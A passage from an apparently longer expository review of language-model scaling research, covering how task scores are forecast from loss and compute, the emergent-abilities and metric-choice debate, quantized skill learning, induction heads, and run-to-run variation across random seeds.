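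Details of the test also matter. Lourie and colleagues compared the 46-task data with data from another group that trained models on some of the same text and used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The studies differed in model design, question wording and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The first study's testing software had a wrong answer key for one task, and Lourie and colleagues excluded that task.

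Inverse curves are the most awkward for step 2, since a lower loss there means a worse result. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered up to $100,000 for important tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. In one of the resulting tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Smaller models got worse at this with scale, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the downward curve would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

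*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports similar reversals on other tasks from the contest. In many of them, the largest model still scored no better than the smallest, and often close to chance. Scores on four tasks kept falling under standard prompting, although worked examples or written-out reasoning could change the pattern. Inverse scaling or smooth improvement over a limited range is therefore weak evidence that the trend will continue.

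### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how five families of models answered individual questions from twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share of questions to 40%, and marking answers simply as right or wrong reduced it further.

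Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one of them, it answers incorrectly. More training can therefore improve the task loss and still turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This would happen if, for example, the right option went from 0.30 to 0.40 while a wrong one went from 0.25 to 0.45.

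In the data, right and wrong options usually gained probability together. This makes sense because a model that has learned what an answer to a physics question looks like will assign more probability to all four options. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The effects of this variation do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right option.

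In 2023, some of the same researchers used the Brier score, a continuous measure, to smooth out sudden jumps in task scores. It hardly helps here because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option in every question separately, but they do not show that this works. Their explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests. On maths problems that the model has to solve in writing, forecasts fail mainly because small models score close to zero.

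### Forecasting methods of 2026

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with near-zero scores by making the test easier. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, and vary the amount of help. Their main example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without help, these models hardly solve anything until they reach 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, even models with a thousandth of that compute solve more than 7% of the problems.

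More help raises scores in much the same way as more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fit a single sigmoid to both:

score ≈ sigmoid(β₁ × log(compute) + β₂ × help + β₃)

A small model with a lot of help then stands in for a larger model with less, and the forecaster predicts the large model's unaided score by setting the help to zero. The full formula also has fitted values for the floor and the ceiling. Using runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the method's forecast was within 3 points of the 25.9% scored by the model with a thousand times as much compute. An ordinary sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models with up to 10²² FLOP were added.

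Across several model families and harder tests, including competition maths, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In the worst case, an ordinary sigmoid fitted to two models that scored near zero predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was 3 points off.

This is direct evidence that progress can be regular even while scores are near zero, and it weakens the claim that nobody can forecast abilities absent from small models. But van Adrichem and colleagues point out that only one of their five families was built for scaling experiments. They also had to average over several training runs to get their best results, because chance differences between runs were large. The method also needs tests with verified, readable solutions, so it is hard to apply to problems nobody has solved.

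Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict task scores instead of choosing a formula. It learned from 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the scores from the first fifth of a new run and the probabilities the model being trained assigned to individual words, the network predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids, even though the sigmoids used the true later loss. The network also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids.

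About 90% of the improvement came from the flexible method and the earlier scores on the task, and the rest from the word probabilities. A version that received only the average loss did no better than one that received no loss. A model's earlier scores on a task therefore predict its next scores better than its average loss does. But the rest of a run uses at most four times the compute already used, much less than the gap between generations of frontier models. Hu and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice tasks.

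In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use pretraining compute instead of loss to estimate how well a model can do after all later training. They use results from thousands of models with public parameters to draw a curve for each of six benchmarks, with about 98% of models scoring below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult maths problems.

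They then checked whether the curves drawn from older models held for newer ones. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the maths problems, scores at a given level of compute kept rising, so the old curve was soon too low. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

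These percentages measure the share of models that exceed the curve, not the error in a forecast score. Each check extended only about three months ahead, and Zhang and colleagues stayed within the range of compute that the older models covered. The results show that the link between compute and attainable scores is fairly stable on some tests, but they don't show that the curves hold for models larger than any yet trained.

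### When the same loss means the same abilities

Loss predicts task scores much better when the models being compared were trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation between a model's loss on one text and its loss on other texts and on tasks depended mainly on the training data. Model size, training settings, the tokenizer and even a completely different network design made little difference.

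Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments*, comparing two designs that differ in where the network rescales its intermediate results. On several tasks easy enough for small models, both designs followed the same curve of score against loss. If this holds in general, a developer who keeps the data fixed can choose between designs by loss alone. The design that needs less compute to reach a given loss will also need less to reach the matching abilities, even if nobody can forecast what those abilities are.

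The same experiments show that the first stage of a forecast can be fragile. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, fits to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because each gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. The two published estimates of the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula differ by 0.13. In the invented example, an error less than half that size changed the score by 17 points.

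Loss does not reliably predict task scores across models trained on different data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. At the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on a reasoning benchmark. Existing public models with the same average loss also scored differently on MMLU. To improve the predictions, Ge and colleagues weighted each token in 550 test passages by how much it matters to a given ability. The weighted loss predicted scores with a typical error of about 3 points. However, they learned the weights from the scores of existing models, so the method relies on abilities that some models already have.

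Loss therefore predicts scores well when the training data stay the same, some of the smaller models already beat guessing, and the score is an average over many tasks or comes from a test with little noise. Researchers comparing designs in a controlled experiment can meet all of these conditions, but forecasts of AGI usually meet none of them. Companies change their data between model generations, later training adds abilities that the pretraining loss does not reflect, and the forecasts concern abilities that current models lack or have only in part.

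Step 2 of the argument is generally right, since models with lower loss do better on most tasks. But it does not establish a fixed relationship between loss and ability that holds across generations of models. If there were one, the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 should have brought a jump in capability, but the general measures did not show a jump.

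## Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

As language models are scaled up, their loss can fall smoothly while their score on a particular task stays at chance and then shoots up. In 2022 several groups collected examples of this and called the new abilities emergent. A year later, researchers at Stanford argued that most of the jumps came from how people had scored the answers. Their argument explains much of the steepness in the published curves, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the rises.

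### The reported jumps

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote that developers can predict a model's loss on a broad mix of text, but not when it will gain a specific ability. They saw this as a paradox and compared it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes.

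GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem hardly rose while model size grew about a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled to 138 billion parameters.

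BIG-Bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks by 450 authors, showed how widespread the pattern was. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of those authors, models improved gradually on tasks that mostly required knowledge, and made sudden "breakthroughs" on tasks that had several steps or used brittle metrics. The BIG-Bench team already suspected the metrics, and Berti and colleagues recount that some of the breakthroughs disappeared when the team gave partial credit.

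*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance up to some scale and clearly better beyond it. The table gives three of them. LaMDA and PaLM are Google model families, and Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses.

| Task | Still near chance | Clearly above chance |
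|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters | GPT-3 with 13 billion (2 × 10²² FLOP), LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³ FLOP) |
| MMLU | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models up to about 10 billion parameters (10²² FLOP) | The largest models of the same families, with 70 to 280 billion (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) |
| Word in Context | The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models (up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP) | PaLM with 540 billion parameters (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |

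Results on the Word in Context benchmark show the risk of reading too much into a model's failure. When GPT-3 did no better than chance, its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective and suggested changing them. PaLM later succeeded without those changes. Wei and colleagues therefore regarded the tasks that no model could yet do as prime candidates for future emergence. Step 3 of the argument for near-term AGI reflects the hope that models will come to do such tasks.

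The scale at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The curves of performance against scale also have few points. The largest Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained with more than 40 times the compute of the second largest, which had 7 billion. Gopher's MMLU score rose somewhere between those two sizes, but nobody measured how abruptly.

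### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, assume that a model gets steadily better at predicting each token, and work out what different metrics would then show. Suppose the right answer to a problem has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

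- probability that the whole answer is right = p^L
- expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

Exact match, which gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, follows the first formula. The second approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Whole answer right (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
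|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

As per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, exact match on a five-token answer rises by about 20 points for each one-token drop in the average number of errors. Between 0.95 and 0.99, it rises at a rate of almost 90 points per token. The curve bends more sharply for longer answers. With 20 tokens, exact match is 1% at p = 0.8, 12% at p = 0.9 and 82% at p = 0.99.

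Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, the formula also means that exact match equals e^(−L × loss). An addition problem has only one right answer, so its loss can fall towards zero, and each time the loss halves, the exact-match score becomes its square root. Successive halvings take a model from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. If each halving takes ten times the parameters, the first tenfold increase adds 3 percentage points and the third adds 24, although both halve the loss.

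A small test set can hide the early part of this curve. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with p = 0.3 gets 0.24% of five-token answers right, so it has a 78% chance of getting all 100 wrong and appearing to have no ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right. One of the tasks for which Wei and colleagues reported a jump had only 32 questions, so each answer was worth about three percentage points.

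Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model picks an option instead of writing a long answer. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade on that question from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as applying a threshold to a hidden score that improves continuously.

But a threshold makes single questions flip from wrong to right, and a benchmark score averages over many questions. If the questions vary in difficulty, models will cross the threshold on some at much smaller scales than on others, and the average will rise gradually. A jump in the average requires many questions to flip at about the same scale, which the threshold alone doesn't explain.

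### Tests of the explanation

In the most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance. As the formula predicts, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer.

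Since only the scoring changed and not the outputs, this shows that the metric had exaggerated the jump. It is weaker evidence that no jump remains. Berti and colleagues point out irregularities in some of the edit-distance curves and the lack of a statistical test of the fit. They also object that the chart with more test data uses a logarithmic axis, on which going from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as going from 10% to 100%. On some problems, the score still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. Four models are also too few to show whether a jump remains. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, and a smooth curve and a sudden rise could both pass through the same four points.

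For BIG-Bench, where many of the models were not public, Schaeffer and colleagues checked which metrics the jumps appeared under. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of them. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. If nearly all tasks used those two metrics, nearly all jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and that the other metrics showed no jump. They add that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some curves would look abrupt by chance.

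The result also depends on what counts as a jump. BIG-Bench's formula divides the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. For scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the difference is 85 points and the typical change is 10, which gives 8.5. Berti and colleagues consider this a discontinuous jump, but by their account the Stanford analysis required a value above 100. A curve that is almost flat before it rises can reach such a value because its typical change is tiny. The Stanford count therefore leaves out curves that climb slowly at first and then steeply.

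LaMDA's outputs were available, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, they used the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. However, a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options, each equally likely to be right. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Both ignore the question, but the second has half the error because it is less confident.

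A smooth decline from 1.5 to 0.75 would therefore show only that the model had become less overconfident. Du and colleagues compared the LaMDA results with the score for uniform guessing and concluded that only the largest model did better. This is uncertain because they had to infer how the Stanford group had normalised the Brier score. If they are right, the chart that seemed to remove the jumps shows an ability that only the largest model has.

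Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count rose suddenly. Another set classified handwritten characters, and an ability seemed to appear when the researchers gave credit only if a network got every image in a group right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying progress is smooth, but not that this happened in any particular language task.

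### When errors are not independent

The derivation treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model's errors can be related, just as a person who forgets to carry a one may get several digits wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of tokens right in five-token answers. If the errors are independent, 33% of the answers are perfect. If every answer is either all right or all wrong, 80% are perfect. The average number of wrong tokens per answer is one in both cases, because it is the sum of the tokens' error rates, whether or not the errors are related.

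The more errors cluster in the same answers, the less exact match exaggerates progress. In the extreme case, where each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match rises exactly as fast as accuracy per token, so any jump would appear in both.

Success probabilities compound across steps even when the steps aren't independent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) defines q as the chance that a step is right, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance of getting all r steps right is then exactly q^r if q is the same at every step, and otherwise the product of the separate values. The same formula applies to work that takes many steps, such as writing software. But q differs from the average accuracy per token, which also counts tokens after a mistake.

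The formula assumes that q improves smoothly. If q jumped, exact match would jump as well. Wei and colleagues made this point before the Stanford paper, observing that strict scoring of final answers cannot explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than chance. The formula also can't produce a score that falls before it rises, unless accuracy per step falls too. Some tasks show this pattern, including the Inverse Scaling tasks on which larger models at first did worse.

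### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had also tried more lenient metrics. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the right answers was already falling while its scores were still near chance. This supports the Stanford view that the scores had hidden real progress. But on the three tasks where the model wrote out its answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply. This change is clearest in the task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet.

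They also rescored three tasks with every metric BIG-Bench offered, including several that give partial credit, and scores still rose sharply under all of them. But metrics that give partial credit can also change steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that ROUGE-L-Sum, which compares the model's answer with several reference answers, drops quickly when errors per token increase slightly. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, usually counts matching runs of up to four words, so errors compound over four words rather than a whole answer. A jump under these metrics is better evidence of a sudden change in ability than a jump under exact match, but the underlying improvement could still be smooth.

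Du and colleagues used metrics that avoid this problem and plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school maths test GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved.

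For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the right option. It stayed flat until the loss at which accuracy began to rise, then rose too. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards the 0.75 that uniform guessing would give. Strict scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation for these two tests. The question format probably isn't either, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks improved late because they are harder.

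Even the smallest of the three models crossed the threshold after enough training, so the threshold is not one of size. Scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the rise is not sudden either, though the bend in the curve makes it hard to extrapolate from the flat part. The value of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer. For the maths tests, Du and colleagues reported only exact match, and the experiments with partly revealed GSM8K solutions have since shown that models make progress on these tests while their unaided scores are close to zero.

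Grammar offers a cleaner continuous measure. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities a model gives to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For most grammatical rules, the difference between the two grew during the same part of training as accuracy did. Performance on different rules improved at different times, while the training loss fell smoothly throughout. We would expect this from Ganguli and colleagues' weather comparison, since many changes at different times can add up to a smooth average.

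Berti and colleagues review further evidence on both sides. Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on ordinary web text mixed with varying shares of invented biographies. The models' learning of the biographical facts jumped sharply as either model size or the share of biographies increased, even when measured by loss. Sun and Wang analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. However, their curves average over models with very different designs and training, so they would look smooth even if each family jumped at a different size.

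When models are trained repeatedly at the same scale, some learn a task and others don't. A single curve can therefore look smooth or abrupt depending on which runs it includes.

### The score that users need

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, neither is useful, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary. Edit distance is an odd way to score arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

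This reply is right about usefulness. If a company needs sums that are correct without checking, a model that gets 3% of them right is worthless and one that gets 95% right may not be, even if the first gets only 2.5 digits wrong per sum on average and the second 0.05. Steady progress can therefore have sudden economic effects. But the reply isn't evidence against the claim that the underlying ability developed gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues were studying how a model's outputs change with scale, and a measure can be informative about that even if no customer would pay for what it measures.

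Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be very important if it helped predict the score people care about. When he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the 2022 paper, the loss on six tasks improved before the scores did, but the researchers had not been able to use this to predict when the scores would rise.

### Smooth in hindsight

Emergence, as the 2022 paper defines it, has two parts, which the Stanford paper calls sharpness and unpredictability. Changing the metric after the results are in can remove the sharpness. Removing the unpredictability requires choosing the metric in advance, fitting a curve to small models' scores, and using it to predict the large model's score correctly. The arithmetic test did not do this, because its data already included the largest GPT-3 model's results.

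Later work has partly met this demand, most directly with the forecasts from loss and from hints described above. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews two more examples. The PassUntil method measures small models' very low success rates precisely enough to extrapolate how likely a larger model is to solve each problem. In DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 different bodies of text, continuous metrics made results on MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and two other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models with a ten-thousandth of the target compute. DataDecide is meant for choosing the better training data, which is easier than forecasting a score.

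Jumps also become easier to predict once researchers have seen a similar one. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used more than 56,000 BIG-Bench results from 51 models to train a small neural network, holding some back to test it. Its predictions explained 94% of the variation in the held-back results for emergent tasks and 95% for the others. One of the most predictable tasks was modified arithmetic, a standard example of emergence.

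The network mostly had to fill gaps in existing results, because it had usually seen how other models did on the same task, or how the same model did with a different number of examples in the prompt. When Ye and colleagues held back entire model families and tasks together, the share of variation the network explained fell to 86%. They expected that it would still be hard to predict a jump from a description of the task alone. If no model has yet shown an ability, forecasters have no earlier jump to learn from.

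Schaeffer made a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) than the paper does, saying of AGI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper claims only that the reported cases of emergent abilities were probably artefacts of the analysis, and explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Seeing AGI coming would require a continuous measure of the relevant abilities, a sufficiently precise forecast and models tested at close enough intervals. The finding that exact match exaggerates jumps in arithmetic does not establish any of these.

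### Smooth progress can be fast

Even where a smooth curve fits, the improvement can be rapid. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If the p^L formula holds and all the sums are equally hard, the loss on the answers must have fallen by 91%, however many tokens an answer has. If each answer has three tokens, the chance of getting each token right rose from 43% to 93%. The first scaling law for parameters predicts that the average loss on text would fall by only 18% over the same increase in size.

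Addition thus improved far faster than the average. A developer who knew only the scaling law for text would have had no reason to expect this. They could have noticed the trend by tracking the loss on addition, but only if they had thought to test addition.

How sudden a change seems also depends on how far apart the models are in size. In the earlier example, where exact match rises from 0.1% to 65% in four halvings of the loss, someone who tests every size sees scores of 3%, 18% and 42% along the way. If a company releases only the first and last models, the public sees a model that is almost always wrong followed by one that is right about two-thirds of the time.

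## What happens inside a model when an ability appears

A smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt changes. Researchers have looked for them in the loss on single tokens, inside networks, and across models that differ only in their random starting point. Some of the jumps they found are real, but the model size at which a jump occurs depends partly on chance and partly on how common the skill is in the training text.

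### How steps add up to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. The commonest quanta reduce the loss most, so training should produce them in order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant. If every quantum lowers the loss equally on the tokens it helps with, the removable loss left after n quanta is the sum of the remaining shares:

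(n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + … ≈ n^−a / a

The loss therefore follows a power law in the number of quanta. With a = 1, the shares are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.645. Learning the first quantum removes 1/1.645, or 61%, of the removable loss.

| Quanta learned | Removable loss left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% |
| 2 | 24.0% |
| 4 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 3.7% |

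After the first few quanta, each doubling of their number roughly halves the removable loss that remains. The model acquires each quantum all at once, but the sixteenth removes only 0.24% of the total removable loss, too little to show up as a step in the loss curve.

Real language models improve far more slowly. In Pythia, a family of openly available research models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size, close to the 0.076 in the first scaling laws. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, this exponent equals a, and halving the remaining loss takes about 4,000 times as many quanta.

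The theory predicts the effect of data less accurately. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data should be a/(a+1), which is always smaller than a, the exponent for parameters. In the first scaling laws, the exponent for parameters was 0.076, which implies 0.071 for data, but the measured value was 0.095. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the exponent for parameters is 0.35, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The theory explains why a power law could arise from discrete steps better than it explains the particular power laws measured.

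Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or an even number. Each subtask used a different set of three bits, and how often the subtasks appeared in the data followed a power law. Loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. This proves that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the required frequencies into the data.

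Pythia's results on ordinary text were less clear. The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could have been noise. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the theory treats skills as independent, although some skills build on others.

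In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a later, much larger experiment, with more than 110 training runs, models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each test token over the course of training. The loss on each token dropped in a similar shape but at very different times, with many drops early and progressively fewer later. Using only the distribution of these times and one average shape for the drop, they could reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell.

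The estimated learning times also proved useful for choosing training data. When a small model was given more of the text whose tokens it was about to learn, its loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. This makes it less likely that the learning times are only a product of the curve fitting. However, an S-shaped curve has a single drop, so the fit finds one main step even where the loss fell in several. The experiment shows that most learning on a token happens within a limited stretch of training, but not that the model acquires an indivisible skill.

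### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change inside language models comes early in training, when induction heads form. These models are transformers, layered networks that contain many attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and passes on information from those with the most weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of heads that together continue a repeated sequence. One head attaches to each token the identity of the token before it. The other, the induction head, uses this to find what followed the current token earlier in the passage, and raises the probability that it comes next. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences.

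Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed, and it was nearly the same in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change was widespread enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because it now predicted "Dursley" instead.

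In small models, there is strong evidence that induction heads caused the change. One-layer models cannot form the pair, and they never showed the rise. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, the rise appeared. Removing the induction heads from trained small models eliminated much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes coincided, and the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training.

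Yin and Steinhardt later found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that induction heads do not explain in-context learning in the usual sense of picking up a task from a few examples. They disabled different heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed intact.

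Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, so the early change may help the later ability develop. But the abrupt rise reported in 2022 was in how well models use earlier text in general, so it is not direct evidence that the learning from examples that impressed Branwen in GPT-3 also appears suddenly.

An abrupt change can also be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads form:

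updates = e^13.54 × B^−0.47 × C^−0.59

B is the number of passages per update and C is their length in tokens. Doubling the length cuts the number of updates by about a third. The formula accounts for 97% of the variation in the experiments.

The steps may themselves have gradual causes. In experiments described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers froze selected activity inside a network while it trained, and traced the sudden formation of induction heads to three interacting parts that each developed continuously. This resembles exact-match scoring, where steady progress on each token makes the score for the whole answer rise steeply. Changes in a model's internals and in its behaviour need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

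### Why one seed jumps and another does not

Before training, a computer fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the data. The random seed determines both, so two models with different seeds can have the same size, data and settings but end up with different parameters. Most published scaling curves contain one run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds per size and on counting with 250. They tested the models on longer problems than any in training. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

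At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters. Some models had learned a method that carried over to longer problems, and others had not. With larger models, the share of successes grew gradually, and so did the average score of the successful runs. An invented example shows what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose failed runs always score 5%:

| Model size | Chance of success | Score of a successful run | Series A | Series B | Average over many runs |
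|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 5% | 60% | 27% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |

Series A and B each have one run per size. In A, the two smaller models failed and the two larger ones succeeded, so its curve jumps from 5% to 70%. In B, every model succeeded, and the curve is a straight line. A's pattern of failures and successes had a 23% chance of occurring, and B's had a 4% chance. Someone who published A would report an emergent ability at size 4, although the chance of success rose by the same 20 points at every step.

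Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in their counting models. Seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the straightest line. The seed number does not account for the difference, because the same seed gives unrelated starting points in networks of different sizes.

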